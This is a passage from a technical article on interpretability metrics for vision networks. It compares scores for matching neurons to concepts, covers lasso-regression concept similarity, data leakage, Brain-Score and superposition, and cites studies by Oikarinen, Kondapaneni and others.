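| Spearman, top-and-random | 80% | 100% | 60% | 20% |
| Precision | 46% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Inverse balanced accuracy | 64% | 60% | 100% | 100% |
| Inverse AUC | 53% | 60% | 100% | 100% |
| Mean activation difference | 60% | 60% | 99% | 100% |
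| Spearman correlation | 64% | 67% | 49% | 44% |
| Accuracy | 24% | 60% | 70% | 70% |

The first five pass. Cosine similarity is Pearson correlation computed without subtracting the averages. Balanced accuracy averages the accuracy on active and on inactive inputs, and inverse balanced accuracy does the same for labelled and unlabelled inputs. WPMI adds up the logarithms of the concept scores on active inputs and subtracts a penalty for common concepts. Oikarinen and colleagues call WPMI and inverse AUPRC borderline because WPMI passes only with some settings and inverse AUPRC fails only for ideal units that are active on half of the inputs.

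Recall can't detect that a concept is too broad, because adding labels leaves the existing ones in place on the inputs where the unit is active, so recall can't fall. Precision can't detect that a concept is too narrow if half its labels are removed at random, since this halves both the numerator and the denominator on average.

These percentages are averages, and there are exceptions. In the final layer of one scene classifier, removing half the labels lowered F1 and IoU for only 57 per cent of the units, while Pearson fell for 99 per cent. Random label changes are a crude model of real naming mistakes, so Oikarinen and colleagues repeated the tests on one network with broader and narrower classes from WordNet, a hierarchy of word meanings. The five scores that had passed still fell in at least 91 per cent of cases.

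### Why rare concepts cause most of the failures

Suppose 100 of 10,000 patches show a tail, and a unit gives 1 on those patches and 0 elsewhere. If 100 other patches are also labeled "tail" by mistake, half of the tail labels are wrong. IoU falls from 1 to 0.5, but accuracy only falls from 1 to 0.99, because the unit and the labels still agree on 9,900 patches.

AUC hardly changes either. It compares each tail patch with each of the 9,900 others, of which 9,800 have a lower label and 100 are tied. Ties count half, so the AUC is 9,850/9,900, or about 0.995.

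We can work out the Pearson correlation for any share p of inputs that contain the concept. The unit is active only on inputs with the concept, all of which still have their labels, so the average of the product a × c is p. The averages of the two lists are p and 2p, which gives a covariance of p − 2p², or p(1 − 2p). The variances are p(1 − p) for the unit and 2p(1 − 2p) for the labels. Therefore

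r = p(1 − 2p) / √[p(1 − p) × 2p(1 − 2p)] = √[(1 − 2p) / (2(1 − p))]

At p = 0.01 this is 0.70, and for rarer concepts it approaches 0.71. The same reasoning gives an AUC of 1 − p / (2(1 − p)), which gets closer to a perfect 1 as the concept gets rarer. (The simulation by Oikarinen and colleagues has AUC falling by 0.008 at p = 0.01 instead of 0.005, which makes no practical difference.)

Inverse AUC and the mean activation difference have the opposite weakness. If we remove 50 of the 100 correct labels, the unit is active on only 50 of the 9,950 unlabelled patches, so inverse AUC is still 0.997 and the mean activation difference is still 0.995.

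When more than a tenth of the inputs contain the concept, every score except recall falls noticeably as labels are added. Each bird attribute in the tests appeared in at least 5 per cent of the photographs, and more scores passed on these attributes than elsewhere. But an ImageNet class makes up only 0.1 per cent of the images, and sparse autoencoder features are designed to activate rarely.

Even Pearson correlation barely distinguishes a name that is too broad from one that is too narrow. Removing half the labels gives r = √[(1 − p) / (2 − p)], which is 0.71 at p = 0.01, while doubling them gives 0.70. IoU is 0.5 in both cases. A correlation of 0.7 may also come from the right name for a unit whose responses vary in strength. Recall and precision can separate the first two cases, since recall is 1 and precision is 0.5 when the name is too broad, and the reverse when it's too narrow. Neither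 works as a score on its own, but both are worth reporting next to the correlation.

### Sampling the top inputs

Labelling is expensive, so researchers who explain language-model neurons have often computed correlations on a small sample, half from the most active inputs and half at random. Oikarinen and colleagues, for example, used 25 inputs from the top 0.2 per cent and 25 random ones. With this top-and-random sampling, Pearson no longer passes the extra-labels test. In the tail example, about 1 per cent of the patches have a false label, so 25 random patches contain none of them 78 per cent of the time. The correlation then stays the same, however many false labels the full dataset has. In the simulation at this frequency, the score fell in 23 per cent of cases, close to the 22 per cent this calculation predicts.

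The sample is mostly inputs that activate the unit, so the score behaves much like recall. Oikarinen and colleagues think this is why explanations of language-model neurons in an earlier study had low F1 scores despite very high correlations of this kind. Sampling the top inputs more heavily does not cause this problem if each input is weighted to correct for its chance of being picked.

### Units whose function is known

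A classifier's output unit for "blue jay" should match the label "blue jay" better than any other label. Oikarinen and colleagues ran a further comparison in ten settings, using such output units as well as units and probes trained on known concepts. They scored every pairing of a unit with a concept and used the area under the precision-recall curve to measure how well the scores ranked correct pairings above incorrect ones. The area is 1 for a perfect ranking and about 0 for guessing. They chose thresholds on 5 per cent of the units and reported results for the rest.

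Pearson had the highest average, 0.88, followed by cosine similarity (0.87), AUPRC (0.84), and F1 and IoU (both 0.81). Recall averaged 0.67 and Spearman 0.09. Top-and-random sampling lowered Pearson to 0.66. The paper suggests that Pearson does better than F1 and IoU because applying a threshold discards information and no single threshold suits every unit.

Precision reached 0.80, nearly as high as F1, even though it fails the missing-labels test. In some of the settings, the wrong names are mostly unrelated classes, which precision can rule out. Recall scored only 0.08, compared with 0.94 for Pearson, in one setting where the available names included 400 broader categories as well as 1,000 ImageNet classes.

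These averages don't show that cosine similarity is sensitive to a constant added to every activation. When Oikarinen and colleagues added 1 to the activations of a set of bird-attribute units, cosine similarity's result fell from 0.90 to 0.04, while Pearson's stayed at 0.89. The added constant makes a unit look active on everything, so it matches concepts that apply to nearly every image. The constant has no functional importance, because the next layer can cancel it.

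Oikarinen and colleagues describe passing the two label tests as necessary but not sufficient for a reliable score. The comparison on known units is also limited, since hidden units may behave differently from output units. Nobody knows the right concept for a hidden unit, so in the label tests the researchers treated the concept with the highest IoU as correct, which may favour IoU somewhat.

### Why Spearman fails here but agreed with Pearson elsewhere

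Spearman comes last in this comparison, yet Kondapaneni and colleagues found it so close to Pearson that they reported only Pearson. The difference probably lies in the data. When c consists of ones and zeros and no two activations are equal, the Spearman correlation is

√[3p(1 − p)] × (2 × inverse AUC − 1)

A perfect unit, with an inverse AUC of 1, has a Spearman correlation of only 0.17 when the fraction of inputs with the concept, p, is 0.01, and 0.05 when p is 0.001. At p = 0.01, the 99 per cent of inputs without the concept all have the same label, but their activations get different ranks, and this meaningless ordering greatly lowers the score. Pearson correlation is less affected because it uses the activations themselves, so small differences between weak activations stay small.

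Kondapaneni and colleagues compared two lists of graded concept coefficients, one class at a time. In pictures of blue jays, a pattern for tails or sky is likely to appear in many of the patches. The order of the weaker coefficients is therefore informative in both lists, so correlating ranks gives similar results to correlating values. This explanation is an inference from the two set-ups. It suggests Spearman is a reasonable choice for comparing extracted concepts but a poor one for comparing a unit with rare yes-or-no labels.

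Spearman might have done considerably better than 0.09 if tied inputs had shared their average rank, as they normally do. With average ranks, Spearman is identical to Pearson for two lists of ones and zeros. But Pearson passed on the ideal units and Spearman failed, so Oikarinen and colleagues presumably ranked ties in some other way.

### Estimating the correlation from a few human labels

Recall requires labels only for the inputs on which a unit is active, whereas Pearson correlation requires them for the whole dataset. This is one reason most human studies have measured recall. With three raters per image, labelling the ImageNet validation set would cost about $600 for a single unit and name. A small random sample would not solve this, because 90 random images will usually contain no example of a concept that occurs in one image out of 1,000.

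Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, a version of *Beyond Top Activations*, use importance sampling to choose which images to label. They first use SigLIP, a vision-language model, to estimate how likely each image is to contain the concept. They standardise these estimates and the unit's activations, multiply the two, and pick images with a probability roughly proportional to the size of the product. Images that matter most for the correlation are therefore the most likely to be selected. To avoid bias, they weight each image in inverse proportion to its probability of selection. This method needed about one-thirtieth as many labels as random sampling for the same error. Sampling by activation alone also helped, but less.

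Raters also make mistakes. In a trial, 13 per cent of their answers disagreed with the dataset's labels. If 100 out of 10,000 images contain a concept, one rater with this error rate would correctly mark 87 of them and wrongly mark about 1,290 others. Oikarinen and colleagues start with a prior probability that the concept is present and update it after each answer with Bayes' rule, rather than averaging the answers. With a prior of 1 per cent, one yes raises the probability to 6 per cent, two raise it to 31 per cent and three to 75 per cent. Taking the prior from SigLIP's prediction for each image cut the cost of the labels by about another factor of five.

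A budget of 72 cents per unit and name paid for 90 images with two raters each. The expected error in the estimated correlation was about 12 per cent of its true value with the SigLIP prior, and 16 per cent with the same prior for every image. These figures come from a trial with five units that had clear concepts, such as "lizard", so the error may well be larger for vaguer names. The full study covered 1,000 pairs of units and names and cost $720. The same accuracy without the two improvements would have cost an estimated $108,000.

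The study compared five automatic naming methods on 200 hidden units from two image classifiers. Linear Explanations, which fits names to the full range of a unit's activations, did best, with an average correlation of 0.19 between its names and the units. The other methods averaged between 0.12 and 0.16. Noisy labels account for some of the low correlations, but even the best single names seem to describe only a small part of what these units do. The SigLIP prior also made a large difference, raising the average for Linear Explanations from 0.15 to 0.24 in the vision transformer. Linear Explanations uses SigLIP to choose its names, so the method and the prior may share mistakes, although the method also came first with the uniform prior.

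### Generated images in recent work

Two naming papers from 2026 still rely heavily on images that a generator produces from the proposed name. This saves labelling, but Oikarinen and colleagues had warned in their tests of the 18 scores that it checks only whether the name is too broad. The generated images all count as having the concept, and nobody labels the ordinary images used as negative examples, some of which may also contain it.

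Bouanani, Berend and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Semantic Projection*, look for a name that fits the images that activate a unit most but not similar images that activate it weakly. How their method compares with Linear Explanations depends on which of three scores is used. Their method beats Linear Explanations by about 11 per cent on average activation for generated images. The two tie at 0.87 on inverse AUC, which compares generated with random images, when both choose from the same standard list of names. Linear Explanations scores higher on correlation with SigLIP's labels for real images, 0.28 to 0.24, but Bouanani and colleagues point out that it has an advantage there because it is fitted to labels of this kind.

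For one channel, their method chose "thatch palm" where Linear Explanations chose "palm". If the channel responded equally to all palms, generated pictures of thatch palms would activate it as strongly as pictures of other palms, so its average activation on the thatch palm pictures couldn't show that the name was too narrow.

*Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (Ji, Hu and colleagues, 2026) measures how often images generated from a unit's proposed name strongly activate that unit. In the second-to-last layer of ResNet-50, the rate was 86 per cent for its names and 58 per cent for those from an earlier method, CLIP-Dissect. Part of the lead may arise because the newer method uses the same measure to reject names. The measure does catch some wrong names. For one unit, the rate was only 26 per cent for "small round beards", compared with 98 per cent for "curly dense coat". But a unit that responded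 to every furry animal would probably also have a high rate for "curly dense coat".

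## How does sparse regression on held-out images measure the match?

A search through single units can miss a concept that the layer clearly contains. On the four blue jay patches, neuron 1 has a correlation of 0.58 with "tail" and neuron 2 a correlation of -0.58, yet neuron 1 minus neuron 2 follows the tail perfectly. Linear regression finds such combinations. It gives each of the layer's d neurons a weight and predicts the concept score of patch i as

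ĉᵢ = b + w₁aᵢ₁ + w₂aᵢ₂ + … + w_d aᵢ_d

where aᵢ₁ is the activation of neuron 1 on that patch and b is a constant. Ordinary least squares picks the weights that minimise the sum of the squared errors (cᵢ − ĉᵢ)².

When there are more neurons than scores to predict, least squares can nearly always reproduce the scores exactly, even if they are random numbers. For example, the last layer of ResNet-18 has 512 neurons, so a regression on 80 patches has about six times as many weights as scores. Testing on held-out images reveals such a fit but doesn't prevent it, so researchers also restrict the weights during fitting.

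### The lasso penalty

The lasso restricts the weights by adding their absolute sizes to the quantity to be minimised. Kondapaneni and colleagues print it in this form:

(1/n) Σ(cᵢ − ĉᵢ)² + λ(|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |w_d|)

The first part is the average squared error over n patches. The second part adds λ times the sum of the absolute weights, so a neuron that would reduce the error only slightly gets a weight of exactly zero. Li and colleagues used the same penalty in *Convergent Learning* to predict one network's channels from another's.

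The penalty favours neurons whose activations have a larger spread. A neuron whose activations run up to 300 can affect the prediction with a tiny weight, which would add almost nothing to the penalty. Researchers therefore first standardise each column by subtracting its average and dividing by its standard deviation, and they usually do the same to c.

The usual way to choose λ is cross-validation. One divides the fitting images into parts, fits the lasso on all but one part for a range of λ values, measures the error on the part left out, and repeats this until each part has been left out once. One then chooses the λ with the lowest average error. Celer, the lasso software that Kondapaneni and colleagues used, can do this automatically for 100 values of λ, the smallest a thousandth of the largest. The final score has to come from images that weren't used to fit the lasso or choose λ, because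 the chosen λ's low error is partly due to luck.

Kondapaneni and colleagues tried several values of λ on a subset of their data, then used 0.1 for every concept. *Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners* (2026), which compares vision models with brain recordings, uses ridge regression, whose penalty on the squared weights shrinks them without setting them to zero. It picks the best of 21 penalty strengths separately for each recording site. Choosing λ separately for each concept seems better for testing whether a layer contains that concept, because applying the same sparsity penalty to every concept puts those spread over many neurons at a disadvantage.

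### How much a spread-out concept loses

Suppose x₁ and x₂ are two standardised units that are uncorrelated with each other, and the concept is their sum, scaled to have a standard deviation of 1:

y = (x₁ + x₂)/√2

Each unit has a correlation of 1/√2, or 0.71, with y, so no single unit can match y better than that. Least squares gives both units a weight of 0.71, so the prediction equals y and its correlation with y is 1.0.

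We can work out each lasso weight separately because the units are uncorrelated. If the correct weight is β, a weight of w adds (w − β)² to the average squared error and λ|w| to the penalty. The sum is smallest at w = β − λ/2. With λ = 0.1, each weight shrinks from 0.707 to 0.657, and the prediction becomes 0.93y. The Pearson correlation is still 1.0, since it doesn't depend on scale. R², the share of the variation in y that the prediction accounts for, is 1 − 0.07², or 0.995.

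If the concept is the sum of m such units divided by √m, each correct weight is 1/√m. The lasso sets all of these weights to zero when 1/√m is at most λ/2. With λ = 0.1, this happens when m is 400 or more.

That result holds for the printed equation, but the Celer software minimises a slightly different one. It divides the squared error by 2n instead of n and leaves the penalty unchanged, so each weight shrinks by λ, twice as much as in the printed version. scikit-learn's *sklearn.linear_model.Lasso*, a widely used alternative, has the same scaling. In an example from Celer's documentation, the inputs and targets are both 0, 1 and 2, and the penalty is 0.1. The fitted weight is 0.85, which is what dividing by 2n gives; dividing by n would give 0.925. If Kondapaneni and colleagues passed the value 0.1 to Celer, as their description suggests, their concepts disappear at 100 units instead of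 400.

| Units sharing the concept | Correlation of each unit with it | Weight (R²) with the printed equation | Weight (R²) with Celer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.66 (0.995) | 0.61 (0.98) |
| 25 | 0.20 | 0.15 (0.94) | 0.10 (0.75) |
| 64 | 0.125 | 0.075 (0.84) | 0.025 (0.36) |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.05 (0.75) | 0 (0) |
| 400 | 0.05 | 0 (0) | 0 (0) |

In this idealised case, Pearson correlation stays at 1.0 as long as the weights are above zero, even as R² falls steadily. Once the weights are all zero, the prediction is the same for every patch and the correlation is undefined.

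With standardised data, the lasso in Celer sets every weight to zero when no neuron's correlation with the concept is larger than λ, regardless of how the neurons correlate with each other. This is unlikely in practice, because neurons in a real layer are rarely all uncorrelated. If the 100 units had a correlation of 0.05 with one another, each would have a correlation of 0.24 with their sum, and the lasso would predict the concept with an R² of 0.83.

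Partial loss seems more likely. Suppose a concept has a correct weight of 0.8 on one unit and 0.1 on each of 36 others, and the units are all uncorrelated. At λ = 0.1, Celer drops the 36 small weights, which leaves a correlation of 0.80. The printed equation keeps them at half their size, which gives a correlation of 0.97. Someone who reimplements the method from the equation could get noticeably different scores for the same networks.

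### Why the test needs new images

Cutting each image into 16 patches gives A 16 times as many rows but much less than 16 times as much information, because patches from the same image share light, camera and background, and neighbouring ones can overlap. If patches from one image go into both the fitting set and the test set, a regression can score well by recognising the photograph rather than the concept. For example, it could predict "water" by learning the colour cast of each photograph taken at a lake.

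Researchers call this problem data leakage, and they have measured it well in medical imaging. In *AI slipping on tiles*, Bussola, Maggio and colleagues (2019) classified small squares cut from microscope slides. They divided the squares between the training and test sets either at random or by patient, keeping all of a patient's squares in the same set. When breast tumours from 82 patients were sorted into eight classes, test accuracy was 94 per cent with the random split. With the split by patient, it was 64 per cent for one classifier and 60 per cent for another. The effect depended on the task, since accuracy in identifying which organ a sample came from was above 99 per cent with either split.

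Leakage alone can produce high test accuracy. Yagis, Atnafu and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of data leakage in brain MRI classification*, randomly labelled 200 people as having Alzheimer's disease or not, and trained three networks on slices of their brain scans. When slices from the same person appeared in both the training and test sets, the networks reached about 95 per cent accuracy. When all of a person's slices were kept in the same set, accuracy was about 50 per cent, the same as guessing.

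All of a person's slices had the same label in that experiment, so a model could get the right answer just by recognising the person. Leakage probably inflates scores less when the label varies within an image. Yilmaz Gunes and Cifci (2026), in *Tumor-area mitosis proportion as an image-derived mitotic phenotype*, looked for dividing cells in patches of lung tumours, where one patient has both positive and negative patches. The AUC was 0.92 when they split the data by patch and 0.89 when they split it by patient. "Tail" is similar, since a photograph of a jay has patches with and without a tail. Backgrounds such as sky or water often fill most of a photograph, so leakage should inflate their scores more.

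These studies trained whole networks, which can memorise more than a linear regression on fixed activations. But leakage can also distort linear fits, and may even reverse a conclusion. *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?* (2024) predicted brain activity from the layers of the language model GPT2-XL while people read short passages. When sentences were shuffled before being split into training and test sets, the layers that scored best were largely those that scored worst when neighbouring sentences stayed together. Layer scores from the two kinds of split had a correlation of -0.93 in one experiment and -0.76 in the other. Artificial features that contained no linguistic information, and only marked which sentences were close together in a passage, also scored very highly on the shuffled split.

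Testing on new images may still not be enough if a test photograph shows the same bird on the same branch as a training photograph. *Auditing Data Leakage in Whole-Slide Image Multimodal Benchmarks* (2026) describes the same problem at larger scales in pathology, where slides from one patient, or patients from one hospital, appear on both sides of the split. The split should keep patches together if they have something in common apart from the concept, such as the scene, patient or hospital.

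### The scoring rule from Brain-Score

Neuroscientists have long used regression to test whether an artificial network's activations can predict how nerve cells respond. Schrimpf, Kubilius and colleagues (2018) turned this into a public benchmark, *Brain-Score*, and Kondapaneni and colleagues adapted its scoring rule for concepts.

Two macaques looked at 2,560 grey pictures of objects pasted onto natural backgrounds while electrodes recorded from 88 sites in V4 and 168 in IT, two brain areas involved in recognising objects. The researchers showed each picture about 50 times and averaged the responses to reduce noise. They used some of the pictures to fit a linear map from a network's activations to each site's responses. They then used the map to predict the responses to the other pictures, and computed the Pearson correlation between predicted and measured responses. An area's score is the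 median correlation across its sites, averaged over several ways of dividing the pictures.

Schrimpf and colleagues found ordinary regression slow and not robust enough with this many activations, so they first reduced the activations to 1,000 principal components, the weighted sums that capture most of the variation. They computed these components from separate ImageNet pictures, so the test pictures had no influence on them. They then used partial least squares, which predicts the response from a small number of weighted sums, here 25, that vary strongly with it.

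The benchmark also shows how the choice of held-out images limits what a score means. It has 40 pictures of each of only 64 objects. Dividing the pictures at random would put nearly every object in both the fitting and the test set, so a high score would show that the map works for new views of the same objects, but not necessarily for new objects.

### Pearson correlation or R²?

Brain-Score uses Pearson correlation on the held-out images, while other work uses R²:

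R² = 1 − Σ(cᵢ − ĉᵢ)² / Σ(cᵢ − c̄)²

The fraction compares the squared errors with those of a prediction that always gives the average score, c̄. A perfect prediction has an R² of 1, and one that is only as accurate as the average has an R² of 0. On held-out data, R² can be negative because the predictions can be less accurate than the average. For example, if three patches have scores of 1, 2 and 3 and the regression predicts 2, 3 and 4, the Pearson correlation is 1 but R² is -0.5. R² cannot exceed the square of the Pearson correlation, and equals it only if no change of scale or offset would improve the predictions.

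Pearson correlation suits extracted concepts better, because their amounts have no meaningful units and the correlation doesn't fall when the lasso shrinks all the weights equally. For a measured quantity such as the area of a cell nucleus, R² is more informative, because it falls when every prediction is off by 20 square micrometres, an error that matters to a pathologist. Reporting both is easy and shows whether a low R² comes from a missing concept or from the wrong scale.

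Graziani and colleagues used R² in the tissue study that introduced Regression Concept Vectors. A Regression Concept Vector is the set of least-squares weights that predict a graded measurement, such as average nucleus area, from a layer's activations. It points in the direction in which the measurement increases fastest. Earlier methods found a concept's direction by separating images with the concept from images without it. Graziani and colleagues fitted the vectors at several layers of a ResNet-101 and plotted R² by layer, averaged over three reruns, to see where each concept becomes readable. All the concepts were readable from early layers except eccentricity, which measures how elongated the nuclei are, and the Euler number, whose fit was unstable. R² is especially unstable when the target barely varies, as may be the case for the Euler number, because dividing by a number close to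 zero turns small errors into large swings.

Graziani and colleagues computed R² over all the concept patches and did not describe a held-out set. They had about 300 patches and used every number in a layer's output without averaging, or about 100,000 numbers per patch in the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-101. An exact least-squares fit to all the patches would have given an R² of 1 for every concept, including the Euler number. The reported values are lower, so the fit can't have been exact on every patch, but the values may still be too high. The contrast between the Euler number and the other concepts is more convincing than the size of any single R².

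They also used R² to keep a poorly fitted concept's score near zero. For 300 other patches, they calculated how quickly the network's tumour output changes along each concept's direction. They divided the average of these rates by their standard deviation and multiplied the result by R² to get the score. In a comparison with random directions, the Euler number had a p-value of 1.0 with this score and 0.01 with TCAV, an older score that only counts how often the output rises along a concept's direction.

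### RSVC's regression score

RSVC uses regression to predict an extracted concept, rather than a nerve cell as in Brain-Score. Suppose one column of network 1's coefficient matrix U represents the "tail" concept, and we want to know whether network 2 has it too. Kondapaneni and colleagues take between 5 and 200 training images of the class, which gives 80 to 3,200 patches, and run them through network 2. They standardise its activations and the tail column, divide the patches into five equal folds, and fit five lasso models with λ = 0.1, each leaving out a different fold. Then they average the five sets of weights.

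The next step uses images from the dataset's validation or test split, which neither the networks nor the regression have seen. Network 1's fixed patterns give the actual amount of the tail concept in each new patch, and the averaged weights predict that amount from network 2's activations. The Pearson correlation between the actual and predicted amounts is the cross-model concept similarity, or CMCS. The procedure then runs in the other direction, predicting network 2's concepts from network 1's activations.

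A λ of 0.1 gives less protection against accidental correlations when a class has few images. With 80 independent patches, more than a third of the neurons unrelated to a concept would still have a correlation with it above 0.1 or below −0.1, compared with practically none with 3,200 patches. Patches from the same image are not independent, so the real number of accidental matches is probably higher. A class with few images may therefore score low because the regression has fitted noise.

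### The same network as a ceiling

To find out how high a score could reasonably go, Kondapaneni and colleagues also predict each concept from the activations of the network it came from, which gives the same-model concept similarity (SMCS). The target, patches and penalty are the same as for the CMCS. If a concept has a CMCS of 0.6 and an SMCS of 0.65, network 2's activations predict it nearly as well as those of the network it came from. If the SMCS were 0.95 instead, a CMCS of 0.6 would suggest that network 2 lacks part of the concept.

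The SMCS falls below 1 even though the concept comes from the same activations that predict it. Kondapaneni and colleagues attribute this to reconstruction error, the part of the activations that the ten patterns leave out, but that can't be the whole explanation. If the amounts in U could be negative, they would be exact weighted sums of the activations, however large the reconstruction error was. Because they can't be negative, the formula for them changes whenever an amount reaches zero, and no single set of weights fits every patch. The penalty and the limited number of patches lower the score further.

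The SMCS was significantly higher than the CMCS, so the regression can find these concepts when they are present. In ResNets, concepts that mattered more to the network's decision tended to be easier to predict. Some vision transformers had important concepts that were hard to predict even from the transformer's own activations, and for those concepts a low CMCS is weak evidence about the other network. The SMCS is only a practical ceiling, because another network could have a neuron that follows a concept more closely than any weighted sum of the original network's activations.

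Brain recordings have a different kind of ceiling, because a nerve cell responds differently each time the animal sees the same picture. *Accuracy of Noise Ceiling Estimators for Brain Scores* (2026) argues that scores only make sense relative to this noise, and warns that the noise is harder to estimate than it looks. RSVC doesn't have this problem with networks, which give the same output every time, but human labels are noisy too. If two independent groups of raters score the same patches and their scores correlate at 0.64, a perfect prediction of what they are trying to rate can be expected to correlate with either group's scores at only √0.64, or 0.8. Schrimpf and colleagues use the same correction when they compare networks with human behaviour.

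### What changes the score

In four comparisons of networks, most concepts had a CMCS above 0.6, but the scores depend on the settings. On the first 200 classes of ImageNet, a higher λ lowered the similarities by setting more weights to zero. Extracting more concepts also adds more poor matches, so an average score from ten concepts isn't comparable with one from twenty.

Changes to the training data had more interesting effects. Kondapaneni and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on NABirds, a collection of labelled bird photographs, and compared it with variants:

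| Difference from the first network | Effect on concept similarity |
|---|---|
| Another random seed | Concepts highly similar |
| No waterbirds (169 classes) in training | Slightly more dissimilar concepts |
| Photographs of cars added to training | Many more dissimilar concepts |
| Trained on ImageNet first | Most dissimilar concepts |

For the networks trained without waterbirds or with added cars, the researchers retrained final layers so that both networks in a pair had the same set of classes. Leaving out the waterbirds reduced accuracy on the full set of birds from 34 to 25 per cent but hardly changed the similarity, so the score doesn't simply track accuracy. The birds-only network couldn't reproduce the concept of the racing stripe on a Shelby Mustang, for example, and sometimes confused it with the colour blue. In the other direction, the network trained with cars was worse at predicting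 some of the birds-only network's concepts, and many of those concepts were hard to interpret.

DINO and MAE, the two transformers with different pretraining, had an average similarity of 0.80 in both directions after further training on birds, and again when the bird training of both was repeated with another seed. Two DINO networks that differed only in this seed scored 0.89. The seed alone therefore doesn't explain the gap of 0.09, but the pretraining task may not explain all of it either, because the two DINO networks started the bird training from the same pretrained weights. Two DINO networks pretrained separately would be a better comparison, and might well score below 0.89.

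Looking at the patches where the prediction is furthest off can help explain a low score. ResNet-50 has a concept for hands lifting barbells that the small vision transformer predicts poorly. The regression overestimates the concept in patches with weight plates and underestimates it in patches with people around the equipment. This suggests that the transformer has features for the gym but none specifically for the lifting. Looking only at the patches where the concept is strongest could miss this, because minimizing squared error favors fitting the largest values.

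### The pink-square test

None of these comparisons has a known right answer, so Kondapaneni and colleagues built one that does. They trained two ResNet-18 networks from scratch on bird photographs, some of which had a 20-by-20-pixel pink square added in a random position. For the first network, the square appeared on 70 per cent of the photographs of one duck species, the common eider, and so helped to identify it. For the second, it appeared on half of all photographs regardless of species, so it did not help to identify any of them. Both networks reached about 34 per cent accuracy.

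Every eider photograph in the test had a square in only some of its patches. A label for whole images would have been useless here because it would never vary. One of the first network's extracted concepts clearly responded to the square. When the regression predicted this concept from the second network's activations, the correlation was about zero. It underestimated the concept in patches with the square and overestimated it in ordinary background.

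The second network's score of zero was specific to the square. The researchers also checked two other eider concepts, one for the bird's black and white plumage and one for water, and the similarity was very high for both. If the second network were bad at predicting anything from the first, these scores would have been low too.

The predictions still varied from patch to patch, so the result also isn't an artefact of the penalty removing every weight. It's good evidence that the measure can detect a large difference between two networks. However, the square was a vivid, artificial object, and the researchers had trained one network to rely on it and the other to ignore it. Differences between ordinary networks are likely to be subtler, and the test didn't establish how small a difference the score can detect.

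### Why the weights don't identify the important neurons

When neurons are correlated, non-zero weights don't reliably show which ones represent the concept, even if the prediction is excellent. The example from Celer's documentation mentioned above is an extreme case, because its two input columns are identical. The lasso gives the first column a weight of 0.85 and the second a weight of 0, but swapping the weights or dividing the 0.85 between the columns would have produced the same predictions and the same penalty.

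Real neurons are rarely identical, but the same thing happens with close copies. *Cluster Stability Selection* (2022) proves that the lasso tends to select only one variable from a highly correlated group, more or less at random. Once one of them is in the model, adding the others improves the fit very little. A slightly different sample of images can therefore produce a different list of neurons with almost the same score.

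Nouraie, Zhu and Muller (2025), in *A Stable Lasso*, note that when an irrelevant variable is highly correlated with relevant ones, the lasso may be unable to tell them apart regardless of the amount of data or the size of the penalty. It could therefore give a neuron for blue feathers weight that belongs to a neuron for tails. The output doesn't show this error because, as *Stabilizing black-box model selection with the inflated argmax* (2024) points out, the lasso returns a single set of variables with no measure of uncertainty.

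One remedy is stability selection, which refits the regression on many random subsamples and counts how often each neuron gets a non-zero weight. But this can underrate neurons that have near-copies. If two near-copies each appear in half of the fits, both can rank below a less informative neuron that has no copy and appears in 60 per cent of them. *Cluster Stability Selection* calls this vote splitting, and avoids it by counting groups of correlated neurons together. RSVC's averaging over five models can cause a similar problem, because if three models use one copy and two use the other, each copy gets only part of the weight.

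To explain a prediction, Kondapaneni and colleagues use a different ranking of neurons, called permutation importance. They shuffle one neuron's activations across the patches and measure how much worse the prediction becomes. For a volleyball concept from ResNet-50, this picked out six ResNet-18 neurons, including one that responds to the edges of nets and to balls high in the air, and another that responds to athletes in indoor gyms. What these neurons respond to helps explain why the regression overestimated the concept in some patches with nets and grids. But shuffling only shows how much the fitted regression depends on a neuron. If two neurons are nearly identical and the lasso has given all the weight to one, shuffling the other doesn't change the prediction.

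A neuron can also get a large weight without tracking the concept. On the blue jay patches, neuron 2 is active only on the head, but its weight is negative and equal in magnitude to neuron 1's. In the sum, it cancels neuron 1's response on the head.

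## Why can a layer contain a concept that no single unit matches?

Researchers call a neuron polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated things, such as parts of cats and parts of cars. Such a neuron is a poor match for "cat" because it is also active on cars. A regression can use other neurons to cancel the response to cars, much as it cancelled the blue jay's head.

Suppose a neuron's activation is the sum of n uncorrelated concepts with equal variance. Its correlation with each concept is 1/√n, which is 0.71 for two concepts, 0.58 for three and 0.32 for ten. Longon, Klindt and Khosla (2025) derive this in *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment* and show that mixing also lowers correlations between neurons in different networks. Suppose one network has a neuron that combines concepts 1 and 2 and another that combines 3 and 4, while a second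 network has one neuron for 2 and 3 and another for 4 and 5. The best-matched neurons share only one of their two concepts, so their correlation is 0.5, even though both networks contain the shared concepts in full.

The usual explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own direction. A layer with 512 neurons can have at most 512 directions at right angles to each other, so any further features interfere with the others. The interference does little harm if few features are present at once, for example when patches with a tail rarely contain a wheel.

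### Superposition also lowers regression scores

Suppose a layer has m neurons, each a fixed weighted sum of n uncorrelated features with equal variance, where n is larger than m. If no neuron is a weighted sum of the others, the R² values from predicting each feature from all the neurons by least squares add up to m, because they are the diagonal entries of a projection onto an m-dimensional space, which always sum to m. The average R² is therefore m/n. With 1,000 features in 100 neurons, it is 0.1, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.32 between a feature and its prediction.

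The same limit applies when predicting one network's activations from another's, as Liu, Issa and colleagues (2026) show in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition*. If two networks encode the same 1,000 features in 100 neurons each, with independent random weights, the R² is only about 0.1.

The features may still be recoverable. Compressed sensing, a theory of how to reconstruct sparse signals from few measurements, guarantees exact recovery of n features under certain conditions if at most k are active at once and the number of neurons is at least on the order of k ln(n/k). For 1,000 features with ten active, k ln(n/k) is about 46, so 100 neurons could be enough. The reconstruction is nonlinear, so least squares doesn't find it.

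Because of superposition, pairs of networks that share only some of their features can score higher than pairs that share all of them. This sometimes happened in simulations by Liu and colleagues, because the networks that shared all their features encoded them in fewer neurons. A low score between a large network and a small one may therefore partly reflect the small one's size. However, the formulas assume uncorrelated features and unrelated encodings. Trained networks may give prominent features dedicated neurons, in which case superposition would lower the scores less.

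### Undoing the mixture with a sparse autoencoder

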